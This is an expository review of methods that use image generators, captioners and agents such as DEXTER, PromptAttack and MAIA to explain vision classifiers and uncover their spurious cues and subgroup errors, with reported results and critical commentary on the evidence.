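In *Discriminative Class Tokens for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Schwartz, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2023) wanted better pictures rather than explanations. Stable Diffusion may draw a tiger when the prompt asks for a "tiger cat", and it gets many details of bird species wrong. The researchers added an invented word to the prompt, as in "A photo of a S tiger cat", and optimised only the embedding of S until a classifier recognised the pictures as tiger cats. To save memory, they computed the gradient only through the last denoising step. Anyone can reuse the resulting embedding in other prompts, but it doesn't correspond to a real word.

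They tested these embeddings on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. A bird classifier recognised 39.7% of the pictures generated without the invented word and 57.9% of those generated with it. The same classifier had guided the optimisation, so they repeated the test with one trained on iNaturalist, a larger dataset of animals and plants. For the 179 species in both datasets, the share rose from 28.5% to 32.8%. The smaller gain suggests that part of the improvement was specific to the guiding classifier, although the iNaturalist classifier also had a harder task because it chooses among 10,000 species.

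The generated birds did become more accurate, however. New classifiers trained only on ordinary generated pictures reached 37.1% accuracy on real photographs of CUB's birds, while those trained only on the improved pictures reached 48.6%.

Some of the pictures also revealed something about the guiding classifier. With an ImageNet classifier, "American lobster" produced a lobster on a plate, and "horizontal bar" produced athletes in a gym. Schwartz and colleagues looked at training photographs of both classes and found that 55% of the lobster photographs showed the lobster as food, with a plate, and 95% of the horizontal-bar photographs included an athlete. They warn that the search may have found only one of several possible solutions. The lobster result supports this, since the plate is missing from nearly half of the lobster training photographs.

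Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, gave the search much more freedom. They optimise the starting noise together with the text embedding, and allow a different embedding at each denoising step. The result is a picture, and what it shows depends on the goal. They used three:

- To find disagreements between two classifiers, they maximise the probability that one assigns to a class minus the probability that the other assigns to it.
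- To find out what a neuron responds to, they maximise its activation.
- To make a counterfactual, they start from a real photograph and change it so that the classifier chooses another class, with a penalty for changing the background.

The search for disagreements produced some of the best evidence for any gradient method, because errors found with generated pictures correctly predicted errors on real photographs. CLIP can classify ImageNet pictures by choosing the class name that best matches each one. Augustin and colleagues compared it with an ordinary classifier and found, from the generated pictures, that CLIP labels waffles "waffle iron" and stone bridges "steel arch bridge". They then found real photographs on the web on which CLIP made the same errors. CLIP also labelled 14% of the viaducts in ImageNet's validation set "steel arch bridge".

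Counterfactuals can give evidence about causes. The researchers tested one neuron using a photograph of a fiddler crab. Raising the neuron's activation added sand to the background, and lowering it removed the sand. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly, even though the crab hardly changed. The neuron therefore seems to respond to sand, which the classifier uses to recognise the crab.

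These two methods are of limited use for naming an unknown class. Schwartz and colleagues include the class name in the prompt. Augustin and colleagues start from the class name when looking for disagreements, and from the objects in the most activating training photographs when studying neurons.

*DiffExplainer* doesn't need a name. It optimises a soft prompt, which is a trainable vector that takes the place of words. For a class c, it looks for the soft prompt t with the lowest value of

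E[−log p(c | G(t, z))]

where G(t, z) is the picture that the generator draws from t with the starting noise z, p(c | …) is the probability that the classifier assigns to c, and E is the average over all z. The program draws new noise at every step, because otherwise the soft prompt would fit a single starting noise and produce poor pictures from any other.

The pictures for CaffeNet's class "dog sled" showed dogs, snow and trees but no sled, and those for "flagpole" showed the US flag. An investigator can also put real words, such as "A texture of", before the soft prompt to find out which textures the class responds to.

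Pennisi and colleagues asked 100 computer science students to compare these pictures with the highlighted parts of real photographs. The students rated the resemblance 3.08 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.40 for pictures from a method that optimises pixels. The difference is statistically clear, but 3.08 is only a moderate resemblance.

The soft prompt doesn't correspond to any text, so the investigator has to look at the pictures and decide what they have in common. The results also depend on the random seed, and some runs produce unclear pictures. Pennisi and colleagues therefore also tried a hard prompt, made of real words. For "bee", they got "a picture of flower cluster".

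### Searching with real words

DEXTER, which several of the same researchers developed, makes this search with real words practical. It uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. The search starts from a sentence with blanks, such as "a picture of a … with … and …", and repeats these steps:

1. Put a soft prompt, a single vector of 768 numbers, in front of the sentence.
2. Let BERT score each of the 30,522 entries in its vocabulary for every blank.
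3. Choose one word for each blank.
4. Translate the words from BERT's vocabulary into CLIP's.
5. Draw a picture of the completed sentence with Stable Diffusion 1.4.
6. Submit the picture to the target classifier and compute the loss.
7. Compute the gradient back to the soft prompt and adjust it.

The networks stay fixed, and only the 768 numbers change. The soft prompt influences which words BERT chooses, but it is never passed to the image generator.

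Step 3 would normally stop the gradient, because a small change in BERT's scores usually doesn't change the chosen word at all. The program uses a technique called Gumbel-softmax to get around this. It adds random noise to every score and picks the word with the highest total, so a word with a probability of 0.05 wins 5% of the time. To compute the gradient, it replaces this choice with a smooth approximation. If lⱼ is the score of word j and gⱼ is its noise, the weight of the word in the approximation is

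exp((lⱼ + gⱼ) / τ) / Σₖ exp((lₖ + gₖ) / τ)

The temperature τ controls how close the approximation is to a definite choice, and DEXTER sets it to 1.

Step 4 is necessary because BERT's and CLIP's vocabularies only partly overlap. The program uses a table with one row for each BERT entry and one column for each of CLIP's 49,408 entries. A row contains a single 1 in the column of the matching entry, or only zeros if there is no match. A word without a match gives CLIP an empty embedding, which is unlikely to produce a useful picture, so the search shifts away from such words.

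In early experiments, the classifier's gradient was often too small to be useful by the time it reached the soft prompt. Carnemolla and colleagues added a second gradient that only has to pass through BERT. For each blank, the program stores the word that has worked best so far, called a pseudo-label, and trains the soft prompt to make BERT choose that word more often.

For a class c, the complete loss is

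L = −log p(c) − Σᵢ log sᵢ(yᵢ)

where p(c) is the classifier's probability for the class, yᵢ is the pseudo-label for blank i, and sᵢ(yᵢ) is BERT's probability for that word. For a neuron inside the network, minus its activation replaces −log p(c).

### A single step

In one of the paper's runs for the class "patio", the best word changed from "head" and "book" to "tree" and "house", then to "courtyard", "terrace" and "patio". The following example illustrates the step from "house" to "courtyard", using invented numbers and a sentence with one blank.

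Suppose "house" is the pseudo-label and the classifier gives its picture a probability of 0.20 for "patio". An improvement must bring the loss below −log 0.20 = 1.61.

1. BERT gives "house" a probability of 0.30 and "courtyard" 0.05. The random noise makes "courtyard" win.
2. The classifier gives the picture of a courtyard a probability of 0.45 for "patio", so the activation loss is −log 0.45 = 0.80.
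3. This is lower than 1.61, so "courtyard" becomes the pseudo-label and 0.80 the new loss to beat.
4. The pseudo-label loss is −log 0.05 = 3.00, and the total loss is 3.80.
5. The gradient of the pseudo-label loss pushes BERT's score for "courtyard" up with a strength of 0.95 and the score for "house" down with a strength of 0.30. The program adjusts the soft prompt accordingly.

"Courtyard" is now more likely to win again, and so are words that BERT treats similarly, such as "terrace".

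The program generates only one picture per step, so a bad word can get a good score by luck. To guard against this, the program compares the average loss of a word's pictures with the loss to beat. This doesn't help the first time a word comes up, because the average is then the loss of a single picture. As the paper describes the rule, a lucky first picture also sets a low loss that better words then have to beat.

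### Do the words produce the right class?

Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER on 30 classes from Salient ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which people have judged whether each class's five most important features for one particular classifier belong to the object or are spurious. All five features belong to the object in 15 of the classes, such as "lion", and all five are spurious in the other 15, such as "miniskirt". They generated 100 pictures from each final sentence and counted how many the classifier put in the right class. This count is what *Domain Bridge* calls relevance.

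| Prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with object features | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| class name | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| captions from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 | 39.8 |
| DEXTER's words | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |

DEXTER's search never receives the class name, yet the words it finds worked about as well as the name for classes that depend on the object. Most of its advantage over the name comes from the other classes, where the name leaves out what the classifier responds to. For "miniskirt", the classifier put 19 of the 100 pictures generated from the name in the class, compared with about 97 for DEXTER's words. For "volleyball", though, the name did better, with 66 pictures in the class compared with about 55 for the words.

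These scores don't measure how often an investigator could identify the class from the words. "Snow and dogs" might get a high score for "dog sled" even if no one guessed the name from it, and Carnemolla and colleagues didn't test whether people could guess class names this way.

The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones matter:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| one blank, no pseudo-labels | 23.7 |
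| one blank, with pseudo-labels | 43.9 |
| several blanks, no pseudo-labels | 11.8 |
| several blanks, with pseudo-labels | 75.4 |

Several blanks help only if the search has pseudo-labels. Without them, the search probably has to choose too many words at once, with too little gradient to guide it. A single blank can't hold a two-word name like "balance beam".

Adding more vectors to the soft prompt did not help either. In a test on eight classes, one vector scored 87.8, three scored 59.8, five scored 73.8 and ten scored 44.5. Scores varied widely between classes, so the order of three and five vectors means little.

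To test whether a bad start could mislead the search, the researchers began with a related but wrong pseudo-label, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The average score was 76.8, compared with 75.4 for a random start, so the search recovers well from a wrong first word.

### Do people see the resemblance?

In a study run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 100 participants each looked at 15 generated pictures meant to explain neurons. Each picture appeared next to a real photograph with a heatmap marking the area that activated the neuron. Participants chose what the two had in common, such as shape, colour, texture or context, or answered "none".

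They more often saw similar meanings or contexts in DEXTER's pictures, and similar shapes, colours or textures in DiffExplainer's. DEXTER's pictures also received fewer "none" answers. One would expect this from the two kinds of prompt, since a word usually names a thing or a place, while a vector can produce a texture that has no name.

The difference between the two sets of answers was statistically significant (p = 0.032), but this p-value overstates the evidence because the test assumes that all answers are independent, and each participant gave several.

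### Birds without the birds

The clearest results come from two classifiers with known spurious cues. Waterbirds is a collection of photographs in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. Carnemolla and colleagues ran the one-blank search four times for each class, excluding the words it had already found. The search returned "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds.

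None of these words names a bird, so an investigator who didn't know the class names would conclude that the classifier distinguishes water from land. The classifier does largely rely on that difference, although its developer intended it to classify birds.

For a classifier that detects blond hair in CelebA portraits, the search found "woman", "person", "head" and "girl". Few of the blond people in CelebA are men, so "woman" and "girl" point to a spurious cue, while "person" and "head" would fit any portrait.

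The researchers then used the words to find the subgroups that the classifiers handle badly. They used CLIP to compare each photograph with the words. If a photograph of a waterbird was closer to the landbird words, they assigned it to the subgroup "waterbird on land". They trained a new classifier with a method that gives extra weight to the subgroup with the most errors. The table shows accuracy in percent.

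| Training method | CelebA, worst subgroup | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst subgroup | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 47.7 | 94.9 | 62.6 | 97.3 |
| subgroups from people's labels | 90.0 | 93.3 | 89.9 | 91.5 |
| subgroups from captions of misclassified photographs | 90.4 | 93.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| subgroups from DEXTER's words | 91.3 | 91.7 | 90.5 | 92.0 |

Four words per class were enough to replace human labels for the subgroups. Accuracy on the worst subgroup improved greatly, while average accuracy fell by a few points. Another method, LADDER, did better on Waterbirds, with 92.4% accuracy on the worst subgroup.

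DEXTER's search for words needs no data, but sorting the photographs and training the new classifier require the photographs and their class labels. The paper's description of DEXTER as needing no data is therefore true only of the search.

### Written reports

DEXTER can also write a report on a class. The program collects 50 pictures that the classifier assigns to the class, and GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, describes each in one sentence. A second copy of the model turns these sentences into the report, which must end with a verdict on whether the class is biased.

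To test the reports, the researchers trained two classifiers to distinguish people aged 20–29 from people aged 50–59, using photographs from FairFace, a balanced collection of portraits. They trained one on equal numbers of men and women, and the other on data with more men than women in the younger group and more women than men in the older group.

Study participants gave the four reports an average of 4.0 out of 5 for how accurately the reports identified the presence or absence of gender bias. A language model gave them 4.5. The researchers treat the two sets of ratings as equivalent because the difference is just under the half point they allowed.

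The ratings are probably too high, because the participants knew whether each classifier was biased before they read its report. The biased classifier's report on the younger group begins with skin tone and facial features, and mentions gender only third, as a "slight focus on the overrepresentation of male subjects". A reader who already knew that men were overrepresented would recognise this as the right answer, but an auditor who didn't might spend more time on skin tone.

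Carnemolla and colleagues also wrote reports from real training photographs and compared them with the reports from generated pictures. The similarity averaged 0.90, where 1 is the maximum. Much of this similarity could come from the fact that all the reports follow the same template and are about faces of the same ages. Comparing each report with the one for the other classifier would have given a useful baseline.

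A test on the 30 ImageNet classes gives better evidence. The researchers took up to five visual details from each report, added them to the class name, and generated 100 new pictures. The average score rose from 64.7 to 81.1, a gain of 16.4 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 25). Scores rose for 20 classes, stayed at 100 for seven, and fell for three. Adding ice hockey players to the prompt for "puck" raised its score from 0 to 79. The clearest failure was "rifle", whose score fell from 85 to 68 when the prompt included people in dark clothing.

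Adding plausible details doesn't always help. The ChatGPT descriptions in the earlier comparison scored lower than the class names alone, so the reports must contain at least some information from the classifier.

The report writer receives the class name and the captions. For an undocumented model, an investigator would have to leave the name out, and the paper doesn't test how well the reports would work without it.

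### What real words cost

Every word in CLIP's vocabulary has an embedding, so a search over all embeddings includes every word. The best soft prompt must therefore activate a class at least as strongly as the best word, and usually more strongly, because most embeddings don't correspond to any word.

*DiG-IN* shows how large a difference gradients can make for a single neuron. Augustin and colleagues studied several neurons that respond to water. Pictures generated from the word "water" activated them only weakly, while optimised pictures did so more strongly than any training photograph. Each neuron responded most strongly to a particular kind of water. However, "water" was only the best noun that a vision-language model had suggested, and a more exact phrase might have narrowed the gap.

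DEXTER's tests don't measure this drawback, because the DiffExplainer entry in its comparison uses captions rather than the soft prompts themselves. The comparison does suggest that describing the result in words afterwards works badly, since the captions scored 39.8, compared with 75.4 for the words DEXTER chose during the search.

The restriction helps because it leaves much less room for meaningless solutions. Six blanks with 30,522 possible entries each allow fewer than 10²⁷ sentences, whereas a vector of 768 numbers has vastly more possible values, many of them far from anything the generator saw in training. A sentence of ordinary words is more likely to produce an ordinary picture, and if the classifier assigns 90 of 100 such pictures to a class, the result is unlikely to come from quirks in a few pixels.

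Words are also easier to check than soft prompts. An investigator can search for real photographs that match "harbor", try the word in another generator, or see what happens to the class without it. A soft prompt works only with the text encoder it was optimised for.

### Gradients or labels?

*UNBOX*, which Carnemolla published with other colleagues a year after DEXTER, works without the classifier's gradients, which DEXTER uses. DEXTER, *UNBOX* and *Domain Bridge* together cover the main levels of access to the classifier.

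| | Domain Bridge | UNBOX | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs from the classifier | hard labels | probabilities | weights and gradients |
| Source of new words | captions of successful pictures | suggestions by a language model | BERT, guided by gradients |
| Reported search time | 150 minutes on one A100 (revised version) | up to about four hours per class on two H100s | about 10 minutes per class on three H100s |
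| Result | short description | list of words | words, pictures and a report |

The times are only roughly comparable because the processors and image generators differ. For example, DEXTER generates images in only four denoising steps. Even at 10 minutes per class, a classifier with 1,000 classes would take about a week.

The main advantage of gradients is that they can be used to find words that would raise the class's probability, even when an image has failed. But following them can also lead to any other change that raises it, including adding patterns that people can't see.

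Augustin and colleagues found that the diffusion model prevents most of these adversarial solutions. They also take 16 random crops of each picture, add noise to them, and average the loss. A hidden pattern usually works only in its exact position, so it rarely still works after cropping and added noise, while a visible object does. A search that uses only labels is less prone to this problem because it gets no information about which pixels to change, but it can still keep descriptions that succeed by accident.

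Gradients can't make up for a generator that draws different classes the same way. Anyone who downloads the bean-leaf model could run DEXTER on it, and the search would favour words that raise the score of one of its three classes relative to the other two, a distinction that the search over ImageNet missed. But if Stable Diffusion draws the same brown spots for "bean rust" and "angular leaf spot", the right words won't score higher than the wrong ones.

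## Can the same loop find subgroups and errors inside a known class?

Someone who knows all of a classifier's class names may still want to know whether it does worse on some subgroups within a class, such as bees on concrete rather than bees on flowers. A search for such subgroups can succeed only if the network distinguishes them in some way. Training doesn't directly encourage this, because the subgroups have the same label.

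### Finer distinctions inside coarse classes

Training even seems to make the network's representations of the two kinds of bee more similar. A network computes its outputs from its last-layer representation, a list of numbers that works like an embedding of the picture. Late in training, the representations of all training pictures with the same label shrink towards a single point, an effect researchers call neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, the representations would no longer differ between the two kinds of bee.

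Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether anything remains. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs without regard to meaning, so that aeroplanes shared a label with dogs, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a ResNet-18 on these five labels until it made no more mistakes on the training pictures, and then tried to recover the original classes:

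1. They reduced the representations in each merged class to two dimensions with t-SNE, a technique that keeps similar items close together.
2. They split each merged class into two clusters.
3. They trained a simple linear classifier on the representations, using the ten clusters as labels.
4. They tested this classifier on CIFAR-10's test photographs with the ten original labels.

It was over 93% accurate, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The clusters are unlabeled, so the researchers tried every way of matching them to the classes and reported the best accuracy. With two clusters in each of five merged classes, there are only 32 ways, far too few to reach 93% by luck. The ten groups appeared early in training, before the collapse into five, and were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

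Dogs and aeroplanes are easy to tell apart, however. Yang and colleagues also trained a network on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, each of which combines five related classes. In one superclass of vehicles, the network mixed up bicycles and motorcycles but kept them apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. In another superclass, it mixed up crabs and lobsters. When the researchers merged the classes at random instead, the network separated them much better. The result also depends on the network's design, since they found the finer structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older design. A network trained on one broad class of diseased leaves might therefore keep no usable distinction between rust and leaf spot.

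Reading these representations requires white-box access. An investigator who sees only hard labels would have trouble even with the class that contains both aeroplanes and dogs, since the refinement loop can get stuck on whichever of the two it finds first.

Ordinary classes can be almost as mixed. A class for grocery stores has to include shelves of fruit as well as shopfronts. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) adapted activation maximisation to show these different kinds of image, which they call facets. Earlier researchers had found that starting the search from different random pictures usually led to the same result. Nguyen and colleagues instead grouped the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten clusters by the network's representations, averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, and started one search from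 each average.

The ten searches for CaffeNet's "grocery store" output produced rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park. The searches for "movie theater" produced rows of seats and the outside of the building by day and by night. Some pictures optimised for "grocery store" scored higher for "custard apple" or "fig" than for "grocery store", probably because many training photographs of grocery stores show little except fruit.

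The method always returns as many facets as the user requests, so getting ten facets doesn't mean that the class has ten kinds. It also needs photographs of the class to start from, and a kind missing from them is unlikely to appear in the results.

Yang and colleagues point out that a network can represent two subgroups separately and still be equally accurate on both. To find weaknesses, an investigator therefore has to compare error rates. DEXTER's words helped with this comparison on labelled photographs. A generator can also supply the pictures, and the investigator then needs only the classifier's answers.

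### Describing the pictures that fail

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, built such a loop more than a year before *Domain Bridge*. Their generator was Google's Imagen and their captioner was DeepMind's Flamingo. The search starts from the name of a class and works as follows:

1. Generate pictures from a plain prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)." The word in brackets comes from WordNet and reduces ambiguity.
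2. Submit them to the classifier, record the share it gets wrong, and keep the misclassified pictures.
3. Group these pictures by the wrong answer and by similarity. This step is optional and saves time.
4. Caption the pictures. Flamingo has to continue the plain prompt, so the class name stays in the caption.
5. Generate new pictures from each caption and measure the share that the classifier gets wrong.
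6. If the share has risen, shorten the caption. Test each of its sentences alone with the plain prompt, and then drop adjectives from the most promising one.

A full caption for the fly describes a blurred green background and an in-focus fly sitting on a yellow flower. Step 6 reduces this to "it is on a flower".

A caption counts as a failure description if it makes errors more likely than the class name alone does. For a classifier f, a class y and a description z, the condition is

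Pr[f(x) ≠ y | x drawn from z and y] > Pr[f(x) ≠ y | x drawn from y]

where x is a generated picture. To study confusion with one particular wrong class ȳ, the researchers replace f(x) ≠ y with f(x) = ȳ on both sides. In their main experiment they counted only serious errors, in which the classifier's three best guesses included neither the right class nor a close relative of it in WordNet.

*Domain Bridge* keeps the pictures that the classifier assigns to the class under study. This loop keeps the pictures that the classifier should have assigned to that class but didn't, so the investigator has to know the class name. While a name for an unknown class should fit nearly everything in the class, a failure description only has to identify a condition under which errors become more common. It can be useful even if the classifier still gets most of the pictures right.

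### Flies on flowers and crayfish in nets

Wiles and colleagues tried this on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They chose three classes at random and picked a wrong class by hand for each. The table shows how often the classifier predicted that wrong class, with and without the description the loop found.

| Right class → wrong class | Added description | Without it | With it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
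| Persian cat → snow leopard | the background is green | 0.00022% | 0.0032% | 14× |
| fly → bee | it is on a flower | 0.0014% | 0.72% | 497× |
| crayfish → chainlink fence | it is in a net | 0.00047% | 1.73% | 3,721× |

The descriptions make sense because bees in photographs often sit on flowers, and a net looks like a wire fence. The crayfish images reveal a different weakness in the classifier than the fly images do, because a picture of a crayfish in a net contains a mesh, and the classifier has to identify which of the two objects is the subject.

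The ratios are imprecise. The researchers generated pictures until they had 20 errors of the chosen kind, so each rate has a standard error of about a fifth of its value. For the fly, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 270 to 920. The direction of the difference is clear, though. When they repeated a smaller version of the test ten times, the difference was statistically significant for both the flower (p = 0.00015) and the net (p = 0.00006).

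Even on a flower, fewer than 1% of the flies were mistaken for bees, though errors of all kinds rose from 0.48% to 4.11%. These percentages are a poor guide to error rates on real photographs, since the same classifier got 8% of ImageNet's test photographs of flies wrong, 16% of the Persian cats and 18% of the crayfish. The researchers suggest that the generator produces more typical examples than people photograph. Comparing the rates for two prompts is more informative than looking at either rate alone.

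Rare errors also take many pictures to find. The error for Persian cats occurred at a rate of 0.00022%, and finding it required 9.1 million pictures. At a guess of one second per picture, one processor would need about 105 days to generate them. The error for crayfish in nets was much more common, so finding it required only about 1,200 pictures.

The loop doesn't necessarily find the best description, either. Wiles and colleagues themselves tried the description "it is walking in the snow" for the Persian cat. The classifier labeled 0.016% of these pictures "snow leopard", five times the rate with a green background, and its overall error rate was 8.15%, compared with 0.64%. A generator given only the words "Persian cat" rarely draws snow, so the loop had few such pictures to caption.

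The researchers published 36 more pairs of classes, this time counting an error when the classifier's top prediction was neither the correct class nor closely related to it. Placing a jeep in the snow raised the share of "snowplow" predictions from 0.30% to 17.86%. Placing a lighthouse on a small island at the horizon raised the share of "submarine" predictions from 0.041% to 12.5%.

For some of the other pairs, it is less clear that the classifier is wrong. When the prompt described a lighter with a flame, the classifier labeled 41.67% of the pictures as candles. It labeled 75% of the pictures of white envelopes with a red dot as ping-pong balls. A person would have to check whether these pictures still clearly show a lighter or an envelope.

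Two vision transformers made the fly error much less often, but the flower still made it more likely, so the weakness isn't peculiar to one ResNet. The flower raised the error rate from 0.0002% to 0.023% for one transformer, a factor of 114, and to 0.0027% for the other, a factor of 13.5.

### Checks with other pictures

A failure description might depend on some oddity in Imagen's pictures, so Wiles and colleagues tested the fly and the crayfish with two other generators, using 30 pictures for each prompt. With OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the classifier mistook no flies for bees when the prompt didn't mention a flower and nine when it did. The number of crayfish it mistook for a fence rose from zero to four. With Stable Diffusion, failures rose from one to two for the fly and from four to 16 for the crayfish.

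They also searched the web for 30 photographs each of "fly", "fly on flower", "crayfish" and "crayfish in net". The classifier mistook two of the flies on flowers for bees and four of the crayfish in nets for a fence, but made neither mistake on the plain "fly" and "crayfish" photographs.

So few photographs can't establish much. If the flower made no difference and two of the 60 fly photographs were going to fail anyway, both would be in the group with flowers about 25% of the time. The corresponding chance is about 6% for the four crayfish and only about 0.1% for DALL-E 2's nine flies. The photographs agree with the generated pictures, but on their own they are weak evidence about the flies. Thirty photographs also can't show how rare an error is without the flower, since finding none is compatible with a true rate of several per cent.

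A larger check used 100 photographs per query and five ResNet-50s that differed only in their random starting weights. On average, the networks mistook 10.3% of flying robins for hummingbirds, compared with 1.1% of robins in general. They mistook 2.7% of lighthouses on small islands for submarines, compared with 0.4% of lighthouses in general. But the researchers list only six pairs with any errors, and for the rest the rate was zero with and without the description. A hundred photographs are too few to confirm or refute an error that happens once in a thousand. All five networks were also tested on the same photographs, so the variation between networks doesn't measure how much the results depended on the choice of photographs.

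The training data can suggest why a classifier makes an error. In one generated picture, a vision transformer classified a mushroom as a snail. Wiles and colleagues looked up the ten ImageNet training photographs whose representations were closest to that of the picture. All ten were labeled "snail" and contained things like human skin and grass, which were absent from the closest photographs of mushrooms. The network may therefore have learned to associate skin and grass with snails, though only a test that changes the background alone could confirm this.

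The researchers also used the method to collect errors in bulk. They captioned the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, which were chosen because classifiers get them wrong, and generated up to 1,000 pictures from each caption. This produced 12,332 pictures that their ResNet-50 misclassified. A second ResNet-50, trained in the same way from different random weights, got 78% of them wrong. Three models pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet still got 39% to 53% wrong. Errors that so many classifiers share are probably not accidents of one network's training, although a badly drawn picture would also mislead all of them.

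### Searching a list of subgroups

The Persian cat in the snow shows what an open-ended search can miss. If the plain prompt hardly ever produces a certain kind of picture, the loop can't detect the classifier's failures on it. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) measured this problem for cars in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*. They combined five colours, five backgrounds and four types of car into 100 subgroups, generated 40,000 pictures from the prompt "An image of a car.", and sorted them with CLIP. At least one subgroup made up less than 0.01% of the pictures, whereas an equal share would have been 1%. When they named the colour, type and background in the prompt, every subgroup made up at least 0.5%.

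Their method, PromptAttack, therefore starts with somebody who knows where the classifier will operate listing the properties that might matter and the possible values of each. A template turns every combination of values into a prompt. The program generates 16 pictures for each prompt, runs the classifier on them, and ranks the subgroups by the median probability assigned to the right class, lowest first. It uses the median so that one or two badly drawn pictures don't decide the result.

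The number of combinations grows quickly as properties are added. For minivans, the researchers listed viewpoints, sizes, colours, kinds of weather and backgrounds, which gave 18,720 subgroups. They tested only 1,230, chosen so that every combination of values for any three of the five properties occurred at least once. At 16 pictures per subgroup, this took 19,680 pictures instead of about 300,000. However, this selection may miss an error that requires four or five particular values at once.

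Testing the search is difficult because nobody knows in advance what errors a real classifier makes. Metzen and colleagues solved this by planting some. They made a classifier for cars and trucks by comparing each picture with the CLIP embeddings of "an image of a car" and "an image of a truck", and then added a trap:

1. Choose a subgroup, such as red vans in a forest.
2. Compare the picture with one phrase for the colour, one for the background and one for the type.
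3. Keep the lowest of these three similarities, so that a picture has to match all the phrases to get a high value.
4. Convert the similarities for "car", "truck" and the trap into probabilities.
5. Answer "truck" if the probabilities of "truck" and the trap together exceed that of "car".

They planted 20 such errors, one at a time, and checked how high the search ranked the right subgroup among the 100. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and at least 16 pictures per subgroup, the ranking was close to perfect. Version 2 did much worse. The researchers think version 1.5 follows the prompt more accurately, for example by giving the right colour to the right object. The test may also favour version 1.5, because CLIP defines the planted errors and version 1.5 uses CLIP's text encoder, while version 2 uses a different one. Picture quality mattered little, and even five denoising steps were enough.

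The search found that real ImageNet classifiers often labelled images generated from the prompt "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest" as "snowplow". A vision transformer did so for 300 of 1,000 images. Changing only the colour, size, weather or background did not mislead it, so a search that changed one property at a time would have missed this error. The researchers offer a plausible explanation: snowplows are often orange and usually appear in snow, and a plough can't be seen from behind.

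VGG16, an older network, classified 25% of these pictures as snowplows, while the newer ConvNeXt-B classified only 1% that way. If the generator had drawn snowplows by mistake, ConvNeXt-B should have recognised them too.

Metzen and colleagues then searched LAION-5B for real photographs that matched the prompt and chose 16 by hand. The classifiers each mistook six to eight of these for snowplows. This supports the finding, but ConvNeXt-B, which hardly ever made this mistake on generated pictures, made it on six of the photographs. Real photographs of orange minivans in the snow may be harder to classify than generated ones. A comparison with ordinary photographs of minivans would have shown how many of the errors were due to the description.

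The researchers also looked for errors on pictures of people, using classifiers with classes for both humans and apes. For some subgroups, including old African men with long hair, the classifiers labeled up to 25% of the pictures "ape", although they were right about most other groups. An error like this would barely change average accuracy, because such a subgroup makes up a tiny part of most test sets.

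The search can't find a weakness involving a property missing from its list, such as a flower under a fly. But captions of failures can suggest new properties, and a systematic search can then test them in combinations that the generator would rarely produce unprompted.

### Agents that design the experiments

These methods still need a person to write the list, or to read a failure description and decide what to test next. Researchers have since used agents for this work, which are language models that can call other programs and plan their next step from the results. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes one called MAIA, built from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures as well as text.

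MAIA writes short Python programs that call a set of tools. It can retrieve the 15 ImageNet photographs that most strongly activate a neuron, generate new pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, edit existing pictures, and measure the neuron's response to any of them. It can also use a second copy of GPT-4V to describe what a group of pictures has in common. The second copy doesn't receive the hypothesis under test, which reduces the risk that it will describe only what the hypothesis predicts.

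Suppose a neuron responds strongly to photographs of people in bow ties. MAIA can generate a dog in a bow tie, or replace the bow tie in a portrait with a plain shirt, and measure whether the activation changes.

To test MAIA on units with known behaviour, Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial neurons from a program that finds objects matching a text. Some responded to a single concept, such as stripes. Some responded to either of two things, such as trains or instruments, and others to one thing only in the presence of another, such as a dog with a leash. Judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the true description and two candidates, and chose the better match:

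| Comparison | Share of choices for the one named first |
|---|---|
| MAIA or MILAN | 73% |
| MAIA or human experts | 53% |
| human experts or MILAN | 83% |

MILAN is an earlier method that describes a neuron from the photographs that activate it most, without running experiments. The human experts had the same tools as MAIA but described only a quarter of the neurons, so the comparisons cover different sets of neurons. MAIA's descriptions were about as good as the experts' on that quarter. These percentages don't show how many of MAIA's descriptions were correct, because judges had to choose one of two descriptions even when both were wrong.

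The researchers also tested descriptions by how well they predict a neuron's response to new pictures. The conference version, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), explains that this test pools the prompts from all the methods, so if one method describes a neuron as responding to trains when it also responds to dogs, another method's prompt for a dog can reveal the omission. MAIA's descriptions predicted the responses better than MILAN's in all the networks tested. MAIA did better with both real photographs and generated pictures than with either alone.

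One application gives stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on judging descriptions. Spawrious is a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds. Each breed usually appears against its own kind of background in the training pictures, but the backgrounds change in the test pictures. A ResNet-18 trained on Spawrious got 73.1% of the test pictures right. MAIA experimented on 50 of the network's neurons and selected 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of the background. A new classifier that used only these neurons got 83.7% right. In the conference version, neurons chosen using MILAN's descriptions gave 78.6%. Choosing 22 neurons using a balanced set of pictures gave 86.5%, but MAIA had no such set.

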